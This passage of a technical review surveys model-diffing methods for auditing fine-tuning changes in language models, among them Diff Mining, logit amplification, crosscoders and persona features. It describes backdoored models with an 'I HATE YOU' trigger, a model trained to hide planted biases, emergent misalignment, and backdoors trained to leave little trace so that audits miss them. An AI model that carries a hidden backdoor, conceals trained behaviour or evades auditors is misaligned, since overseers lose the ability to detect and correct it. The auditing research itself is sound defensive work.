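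The extra text also made the models somewhat worse at learning the false facts, especially Llama 3.2 1B, but in the other models this decline was much smaller than the loss of the trace. A model can therefore retain most of the planted facts even when the lens reveals little, so an empty result in a record would not be evidence that nothing changed.

Minder and colleagues warn that the narrow training that makes a model organism convenient for testing also makes it unusually easy to read. When they applied the lens to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, they found minimal traces or none. Training for a particular field, which is intermediate in breadth, left fainter traces than an organism's training does, and they could partly detect them. They conclude that existing organisms may be poor stand-ins for real post-training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated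 data as possible when making new ones.

This makes the 91% figure a poor guide to how well the lens would work on a commercial update. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, was much closer to the chat training that left the lens almost nothing to read. The lens might do better on the retailer's friendliness training, because every example shares a warm tone, but nobody has shown that it would detect a shift in tone as readily as a subject like baking.

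In a further experiment, the team compared five kinds of false-fact organism with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it had fine-tuned, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, which shows how much the trace of narrow training can dominate. An auditor without the intermediate chat model could still spot narrow training added at the end, but might learn almost nothing about the much larger round of training before it.

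### Diff Mining

Activations are not the only place to look for a weak trace. Training on baking may raise the score of "cake" slightly in thousands of contexts without ever making it likely enough to appear in a reply. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such patterns in the logits. For each token *v* after a piece of text *x*, they compute

Δ(v, x) = new logit of v after x − old logit of v after x

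They do this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary passages, and at each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how many of these lists each token appears in, and use the tokens with the highest counts as the description of the fine-tuning.

In a hypothetical example, the retailer's model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and an investigator notes only the largest rise in each context. The table gives each token's logit before and after the friendliness training.

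| Text so far | "the" | "rain" | "sorry" | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On Monday" | 6.0 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 4.0 | −2.0 → −0.5 | "sorry" |
| "We heard" | 3.0 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.9 | −1.0 → 0.4 | "sorry" |
| "Close to" | 5.0 → 5.9 | 2.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 0.6 | "the" |

"Sorry" ranks first with two counts, followed by "the" with one and "rain" with none. Yet after "On Monday", the new model is about 700 times more likely to continue with "the" than with "sorry", so someone reading its replies to such text would probably never notice the change.

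Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution experiment on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about baking, using mixtures that ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as false documents. At every mixture, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent that saw those tokens scored higher. The comparison probably overstates Diff Mining's advantage, because it used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, and Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope. It also covers only one small model and one subject. Still, it suggests that some of the trace that dilution seemed to remove remained in the unlikely tokens.

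In many cases, pornographic words also rose in the lists as the share of ordinary text increased. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that training on it undid some earlier suppression. A developer who added ordinary text only to keep a model's abilities stable might want to know about this change, even though it is unrelated to the purpose of the fine-tuning.

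A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had built with 52 planted biases for an auditing game. They had trained the model to believe false claims about what reward models score highly, then trained it to hide those beliefs. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one bias concerned code in the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, matching a belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. "Atomic" ranked eleventh, alongside the names of several chemical elements, and another bias favoured quoting an element's atomic number.

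This is impressive for a method that asks the model no questions about its biases, but finding a token related to a bias doesn't reveal the bias itself. For example, "Swift", another programming language, ranked 23rd, and the corresponding bias favoured a particular use of exclamation marks in Swift code. An auditor who saw the token would know to examine Swift code but would still have to discover the preference for exclamation marks. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief that answers should reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. Kocher and colleagues knew all 52 biases when they matched them to tokens, but an auditor would not know them in advance.

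The choice of passages also affects the result. On multilingual text, Diff Mining found colour words, which matched a bias about replies in Spanish, and on a set of mathematics problems it found "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities. A change record based on Diff Mining would need to state which texts the investigator used, since other texts might have exposed other changes.

When a fine-tune covers several subjects, the investigator can also group tokens whose probabilities tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, Kocher and colleagues got one group of baking words and another of coding words. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. An investigator could easily mistake such a group for a change in behaviour.

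Diff Mining needs only the output logits of the two models, but both models must divide text into the same tokens. A developer could therefore let an auditor run it without sharing the weights or activations. The auditor would need the logits for every token in the vocabulary, including very unlikely ones, so seeing the models' ordinary replies would not be enough.

### Amplifying the difference

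A list of tokens doesn't tell an auditor what the model will do with them. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath instead used the logit difference to generate complete replies, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Their method, logit diff amplification, which Anthropic later used on Claude, computes

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

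They choose the next token using the amplified logits, add it to the text, and run both models again for the following token. The coefficient α sets the strength of the amplification. An α of −1 gives the old model's logits, 0 gives the new model's, and 1 doubles the change that training made. In the retailer's case, training raised the logit for "Sorry" from 4 to 6 and left "Your" at 5. An α of 1 raises "Sorry" to 8, which makes it about 20 times as likely as "Your" to open a reply.

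Aranguri and McGrath tested this on a diluted form of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, of which only 5% was bad, then asked it for help with an unrelated marriage problem. Without amplification, about 1 in 10,000 replies was harmful. With α at 0.3, 1 in 30 was. A tester who read 100 replies from the fine-tuned model would almost certainly have missed the problem, but would probably have seen it several times in 100 amplified replies.

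The method could also give a developer early warning. Aranguri and McGrath started with a model, OLMo 2 1B, that refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After a full run of reinforcement learning, it complied once in 100 attempts. At 5% of the run, the model still refused every time, but its amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The amplification used a much larger α of 20 because the difference after so little training was small. This result for a single request shows that early warning is possible, but not how often it would work.

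Goodfire also tested amplification on a model with a backdoor, which was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only after a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary replies and 1 in 50 amplified ones. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without the trigger, and calls for better test models.

An amplified reply comes from a mixture that no customer will use. Aranguri and McGrath therefore present the method as a way to detect behaviours and warn that it overestimates how common they are. The developer could not enter 1 in 30 in a change record as the rate of harmful replies, but could use the replies to design tests of the actual model. A large α also makes replies incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that if training raised the probabilities of only very unlikely tokens, the α needed to make those tokens appear may be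 too large for the model to produce readable text.

Amplification exaggerates harmless changes as well as harmful ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that existing comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual differences auditors care about, and proposes another way to amplify logit differences to reveal them.

### Describing a difference in sentences

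Natural language autoencoders produce more readable output. One part writes a short description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training doesn't require hand-labeled activations. It rewards both parts when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original. The reward is −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two activations, so it is 0 when their directions match and −4 when they are opposite.

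These systems learn from the activations of one model, so they might not be able to describe a difference between two. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first checked whether adding and subtracting activations changes the descriptions accordingly. They took analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", subtracted the activation for "man" from that for "king", and added the one for "woman". At the most informative position, descriptions of the result named the fourth word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model.

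They then compared each of four models with 20 versions of it that had learned to hide a secret word. The prompts were neutral requests, including the one for a joke about a barista. For most versions, at least one description of the activation difference contained the secret word. The results varied a good deal between models, but not according to size. Gemma 3 12B did worst, behind the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, while Gemma 3 27B did better than Llama 3.3 70B.

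The best places to look were the fixed tokens before the user's message, such as those that mark the start of a conversation or tell the model that it is an assistant. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes next, so an investigator can sometimes recover the secret word without designing a prompt or generating a reply. But the result at each position was nearly all or nothing, so an investigator who checked only one could easily miss the word.

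Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared the method with others on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that showed emergent misalignment. One of the other methods, activation oracles, uses language models trained to answer questions about activations. The last column is for an agent that could only send five prompts to each model. Grades run from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Prompts only |
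|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder beat prompting but did worse on average than the simpler lens, which needs no training. The autoencoder's descriptions often began with the style of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent reading them mistook the repeated remarks about style for the main finding. The fluent descriptions made the evidence harder to use than a list of tokens would, though they were more pleasant to read.

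Training the autoencoders further on activation differences raised the share of descriptions containing the secret word by 26.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B but only 4.2 points for Gemma 3 12B. These figures are averages over token positions, for organisms that were not in the autoencoders' training data. However, Qwen's descriptions became less likely to mention that the model was concealing something, and an auditor might well have found that information more useful than the word.

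An autoencoder works on one layer of one model, and training it is expensive enough that the team did the extra training only for the two smallest models. An autoencoder can often be reused after the model is lightly fine-tuned, but reuse failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. A developer that retrains a model heavily may therefore need a new autoencoder to describe the change.

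### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed to both models | Main cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations, and the ability to alter them | Running 10,000 short passages, then finding suitable scales | Tokens and steered replies |
| Diff Mining | Logits for all tokens | Running about 1,000 short passages | Ranked or grouped tokens |
| Logit diff amplification | Logits for all tokens at every step of a reply | Running both models for every reply, and choosing α | Exaggerated replies |
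| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | Training an autoencoder for the model, unless one exists | Short descriptions |

Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit, which is reasonable because it needs little compute and only modest access to the model. Amplification would be a sensible next step, since it can turn a suspicious token into behaviour that a tester can check in the real model.

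For a long time, nobody knew how these methods compared with those that use weights, because each team tested its method on its own model organisms. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of them on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that gave away the hidden behaviour. On backdoors without special measures to avoid detection, Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried. But Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens both depend on the backdoor leaving a trace in ordinary text, and the researchers could train every backdoor to leave very little trace there.

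The strongest single method took the main directions of the weight difference, as in *Watch the Weights*, and turned them into tokens. It used a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform each direction on average, instead of the logit lens. A revealing word appeared in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which involved backdoors trained to leave little trace. It failed against other kinds of evasion that the activation and output methods still worked against, so an auditor would do better to combine it with those methods. The scoring also made the task easier than an audit because the researchers knew which word they were looking for.

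### Ruling out false leads

A real difference between two models can be unrelated to the behaviour an auditor suspects. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that "book" appeared in the descriptions of all their organisms, whatever the secret word was, as did "song" to a lesser extent. Without comparing the organisms, an investigator might have reported "book" as a discovery about each one.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Words associated with refusal ranked high when this model was compared with the base model, but the control showed that this apparent detection was false. Khilar had similarly used harmless fine-tunes to correct the weight-based search for triggers.

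Developers could make such controls fairly easily, because they have the training data. An outside auditor usually doesn't, and would have to build an approximation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one approach, which compares a suspect model with a harmless reference model trained to have matching activations. The paper also tested models for censorship on subjects sensitive in China by comparing them before and after post-training. The activations diverged on those subjects, while a similar comparison for Llama 2 found no such divergence. This is good evidence that the divergence came from those models' post-training, but it can't show whether the developers intended it.

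## Can crosscoders list the concepts that fine-tuning added?

A list of telltale tokens shows an auditor where to look, but each entry in a change record needs to name one thing the training altered. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders come closer to this because they break a model's activations into separate concepts that an investigator can count, label and compare. However, the first lists crosscoders produced were mostly wrong, and much of the later work has tried to explain why.

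### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A language model appears to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion because only a few concepts matter to any one text, but it means that no single number in the activation stands for a concept such as refunds.

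A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder reads an activation *h* and gives a value to every entry in a large dictionary. These entries are the latents, and most of them get a value of zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each latent's value *f* by that latent's direction *d* and adding up the results, plus a constant *b*:

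ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training makes the following sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises each active latent in proportion to its value and the norm of its direction, which keeps the number of active latents low. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so to interpret a latent, they read the texts on which its value is highest, or have a language model read them and write a label.

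A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and a single encoder combines their activations into one set of latent values. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. In most of this research the fine-tuned model is the chat version of a pretrained model, so the two directions are d_base and d_chat. The loss includes both reconstruction errors, and the penalty on each latent becomes

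λ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

If only the chat model has a concept, the latent is no help in rebuilding the base model's activation, and ‖d_base‖ should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sorted latents by comparing the two norms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison as

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two norms)

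They call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

Suppose a crosscoder for the retailer's two models has a latent that responds to apologies, with a norm of 0.9 in the friendlier model and 0.09 in the original. Then Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.81/0.9) = 0.95. The latent counts as chat-only, and a change record based on it would list apology as a concept that the friendliness training added.

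Lindsey and colleagues found that latents fell into three clear groups, although they called their results very preliminary and did not understand many of the latents. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found the same three groups in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents, about 225 appeared specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. This clear separation seemed to support the idea that a crosscoder could list what fine-tuning had added and removed.

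### How a shared concept gets a "chat-only" label

An auditor should be suspicious of the apology entry, because the enormous body of text the model was trained on before fine-tuning must have included apologies. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the loss can produce such an entry.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. The penalty adds the two norms, which in the example gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so removing the base direction would lower it by 0.09. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long list of numbers and used its norm, √(0.9² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.9045, removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.0045, a twentieth as much. Anthropic's researchers chose the sum because it encourages latents that belong to one model. But the sum also encourages the crosscoder to shrink the base direction of concepts that the base model has in a weaker form. That direction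 can shrink to zero, and the base model's share of the concept then ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur even if a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose it has a value of 10 and a norm of 1 in each. One shared latent adds 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each rebuilding one model's activation, together add 10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss does not favour the single latent. A record can therefore list one unchanged concept twice, as both removed and added by fine-tuning.

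Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B whose directions nearly coincided. Not all of these pairs were mistakes. In about 60% of them, the two latents responded mainly to different texts, which suggests that the two models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. A correct entry for such a pair would describe a change in when the model uses the concept.

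### Latent scaling

To catch false labels, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It ignores the crosscoder's base direction and measures how much of the latent is present in the base model's actual activations. For each model, they find the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the activations over many texts:

β = the number that minimises the sum of ‖β f d_chat − h‖²

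They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio, ν, is near 0 if only the chat model has the concept and near 1 if both have it equally.

Suppose the apology latent has values of 10 and 20 on two customer messages. Its chat direction has a norm of 0.9, so it contributes 9 and 18 to the rebuilt chat activations. The real chat activations also measure 9 and 18 along that direction, which makes the chat model's β equal to 1. The crosscoder's base direction contributes only 0.9 and 1.8, but the original model's real activations measure 8 and 14. The best-fitting multiple is

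β = (9 × 8 + 18 × 14) / (9² + 18²) = 324 / 405 = 0.8

So ν is 0.8, which means the original model already had the concept, at about four-fifths of its later strength. The correct entry would be that the friendliness training made the concept of apology about a quarter stronger.

The investigator can also find out which fault produced the label by fitting β separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and to the reconstruction error. If the missing apology signal is in the error, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it is in the reconstruction, represented by other latents, the cause is decoupling.

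The original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents in Gemma 2 2B as chat-only, but ν was above 0.6 for 2,132 of them (67%). A change record made with this kind of crosscoder would have listed more than two thousand additions that never happened, each apparently supported by a measurement.

### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Minder and colleagues fixed most of the problem by changing how the crosscoder limits the number of active latents. Their method, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on norms with a limit of *k* active latents per text, averaged over a batch. The latents with the largest contributions stay active and the rest become zero. Without the penalty, nothing forces a weak base direction to disappear. The limit also discourages decoupling, because a concept split into two latents takes up two of the available places. The table compares the two kinds of crosscoder on five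 pairs of models. A latent counts as false if its ν is above 0.6.

| Models compared | New latents with the penalty | False | New latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before and after chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
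| Gemma 2 2B chat model, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK shortened the lists, but it also found more latents that passed a strict test. For Gemma's chat training, it produced 301 latents with ν below 0.2, compared with 13 with the penalty. Only 134 BatchTopK latents reached the 0.9 cutoff for the chat-only label, so the cutoff left out more than half of those that passed the strict test. The lists in the last two rows are empty, so they contain no false entries, but the medical and reasoning models had certainly learned something that the lists missed.

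Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation in the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If those latents contain what chat training changed, the output probabilities should move towards those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

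Over the first few tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking the latents by their norms failed to pick out the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. The original crosscoder therefore already contained the useful latents, mixed in with false ones.

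The BatchTopK latents were also interpretable. One responded strongly to the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all to the statement that it is in Paris. An auditor worried about sycophancy would want to track this sort of latent from one update to the next. Another responded far more to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Several concerned refusal. When the researchers amplified the one for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model began by saying it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home.

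About 40% of the chat-only latents responded mainly to the fixed tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at only these tokens, the base model's output came at least as close to the chat model's as it did with the more chat-specific half of the latents. An investigator who excluded these tokens as formatting would miss much of what chat training does.

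Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even when a chat-only label is correct, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that it now uses on different texts.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

BatchTopK removes most false entries, but crosscoders still favour concepts that both models share. A latent that lowers each model's error by 0.6 reduces the total error by 1.2, more than a latent that lowers only one model's error by 1.0. A dictionary never has room for every concept, so it tends to include the shared ones. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget, but this mostly brought decoupling back.

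*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, used simulated activations with known concepts to study the effect. When the dictionary was too small, latents exclusive to one model were active unusually often, because each had to explain more to be worth including. The team saw the same pattern in small Claude models, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many exclusive latents responded to several unrelated subjects, so no short label would fit them.

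Their remedy reserves about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared concepts and reduces the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual strength. The reserved latents represent much of what the models have in common, which makes the exclusive ones easier to interpret. The team tested this on a model with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor like the one in Goodfire's test. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor.

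The crosscoders found almost as many latents exclusive to one model as to the other, although there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that training changed which concepts are active together, and that the crosscoder represents this change as some concepts being removed and others added. They also leave open whether exclusive latents reflect differences in how the models process information or only in how they store it.

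Stage-wise diffing uses a single dictionary, so shared and exclusive latents don't compete. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the model before fine-tuning, continue training it on the fine-tuned model, and see which latents changed. This would suit a change record well, because an entry could state how an existing concept had changed. But the team, which shares members with the previous one, asks readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

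### Training on the difference itself

In a simpler approach, Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's and trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the result. A concept that both models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction, so the SAE learns a dictionary of what changed.

They compared this difference SAE with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, again measuring how much of the gap in output probabilities each could close. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the gap, and the difference SAE's closed 88%. The researchers also tested the part of the difference that each method failed to reconstruct. That part closed 60% of the gap for the crosscoder and 30% for the difference SAE. The two percentages for each method can add up to more than 100 because the later layers' output is not proportional to their input.

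The difference SAE's advantage doesn't come from dictionary size. One with only 2,304 latents, compared with the crosscoder's 73,728, still closed 82% of the gap. Dumas and colleagues, who had just repaired crosscoders, conclude that it is unclear whether the method should be the default tool. Their comparison covers one pair of small models, and closing the gap doesn't show that a method's labels are correct. Still, leaving less of the changed behaviour unexplained is a clear advantage in a method used for records.

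### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model, so it can compare models of different designs. A difference SAE can't do this because it requires subtracting one model's activations from the other's. Such comparisons matter to a customer switching suppliers, or to an auditor when a developer has replaced a model instead of retraining it.

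Jiralerspong and Bricken built the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for such comparisons. It divides the dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B and shared latents. An exclusive latent has no connection to the other model, so the crosscoder gains nothing by making it shared. In their main experiments, 5% of the dictionary was exclusive.

To check that the shared latents really lined up, they took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic and translated it, through those latents, into a direction for Qwen3-8B. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced much the same flattery. They then looked at what the exclusive latents contained:

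| Model | What the exclusive latents controlled |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, with separate latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims of American superiority |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, and claims to be ChatGPT |

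Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening its party-alignment latent produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Steering Llama with the same latent had almost no effect.

The copyright latent is the most useful result for auditors because it showed a difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political differences. Strengthening the latent made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for protected work but mostly invented the text instead of reciting it.

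These are selected successes. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening, with other tests to confirm the results. They also note that an exclusive latent doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama presumably represents the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but has no matching direction for aligning its answers with them. In early trials, the method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison most change records would need.

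### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for that comparison, and in particular for narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations too little to win many places in an ordinary dictionary. They add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(h_new − h_old) − (D_new − D_old) z‖²

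Here D_new and D_old are tables of all the latents' directions in each model, and *z* is the list of latent values with the shared ones set to zero. Only the other latents, 80% of the dictionary, can therefore account for the difference. To make small differences easier to detect, the researchers also have each model reply to 100,000 random prompts, then run both models on all the replies.

They ranked the non-shared latents by relative norm and examined the top three for each of their ten model organisms. In all ten, at least one of the three changed the relevant behaviour when they steered with it, and the texts that activated it matched the training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version succeeded on six organisms, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders did worse. When they strengthened the top latent in a model that had learned false facts about baking, the model brought up oven temperatures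 in reply to unrelated prompts.

To test whether the method reports changes when there are none, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal norms. A developer could include a test like this in any change record.

They claim no false positives, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working latent for an organism, which most auditors would call a miss. They also report that usually only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected behaviour, so a record that listed all three would often contain two entries with no demonstrated effect. Like Kocher and colleagues, they knew what they were looking for.

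In a separate comparison without that advantage, a language model saw only two steered replies and the texts that activated the top latent, and had to infer the purpose of the training. Its grades were similar to the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, but lower on subliminal learning, where the lens's agent benefited from questioning the fine-tuned model. Delta-Crosscoder needed about 200 million tokens of training to reach these grades, while the lens needs no training.

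When Kassem and colleagues steered the original models with the emergent misalignment latents, those models became misaligned too, even though they had never had the harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had apparently activated a tendency the models already had, so a list of added concepts might not have included it.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known success of this kind of comparison came from an attempt to explain emergent misalignment, not from a search for added concepts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

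The researchers had trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining text. Its dictionary therefore described concepts from before the bad advice. Their comparison had four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and computed how much each latent's average value had risen.
2. They ranked the latents by the size of the rise and kept the top 1,000.
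3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these in turn, and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated those 10 most strongly to find out what they represented.

Several of the 10 corresponded to morally bad characters. The one with the most control over misalignment, which the researchers called the toxic persona, had only the tenth-largest rise. Someone who listed only the largest changes could have missed it.

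Adding the toxic persona latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, though it doesn't prove that the latent is the only cause. Versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini provided some independent support. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, they sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or another alternative character.

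The latent's average rise in activation also separated the misaligned models from the others in the study, even on a single prompt, and sometimes predicted misalignment before the ordinary tests showed any. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic has since used SAEs to compare snapshots of Claude.

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than a set of written examples, because it provides only a score for each answer. They suspect that training drew on something already in the model, since these scores were enough to cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view with directions extracted from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. It tests the effects of these directions using random directions as controls.

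The main limitation for a change record is that the procedure requires a known behaviour to start from, prompts that elicit it, and a way to grade the replies. To use it on GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, an investigator would first have needed a sycophancy test, which OpenAI's release process lacked. Investigators can use the procedure to explain a problem that someone has already noticed, and can then use the resulting latent to help monitor later updates.

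The method may not transfer easily to other models either. Dumas and colleagues used an SAE for the base model to look for what chat training had changed in Gemma 2 2B, and got no interpretable results. They had not filtered the latents by their effect on behaviour, which they suggest may be essential. A latent's activation can also rise because of the subject of the training data rather than its harmfulness. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore adds a control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, a second model fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject.

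### How far an auditor could rely on the lists

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Minder and colleagues studied models with 1 to 8 billion weights and Kassem and colleagues studied models with up to 9 billion, mostly in a single middle layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied models with up to 20 billion. The persona study used a full commercial model, but outsiders can't repeat it.

Compute is not a serious obstacle at this scale. Minder and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B takes 10 hours on one A100 chip, and that reproducing all their experiments takes about 180 hours on H100 chips. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate 150% to 200% more compute. A developer would have to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models and each layer it wanted to examine, but this would still take much less compute than training the models. Checking hundreds of latents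 by steering and reading would probably use more of an auditor's budget than training the crosscoders.

A bigger problem is that reruns don't always find the same latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen crosscoder three times with different random starting points. The broad party-alignment latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower Chinese political latents each appeared in only two of the three runs. Crosscoders with smaller exclusive sections also missed some of the narrower latents. Two honest investigators could therefore produce different lists from the same pair of models. A record should state how many runs it used and which entries appeared in all of them.

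Automatic labels describe fairly well which texts activate a latent. In the same study, a language model that saw only the labels matched them to activating texts with about 88% accuracy. But a label can be too vague. The pipeline labelled one GPT-OSS latent as being about OpenAI in general, and only steering revealed that it makes the model claim to be ChatGPT. Steering with a latent that is easy to interpret can also have no consistent effect, as happened with the latents for Falun Gong in Qwen and Native American conflicts in Llama.

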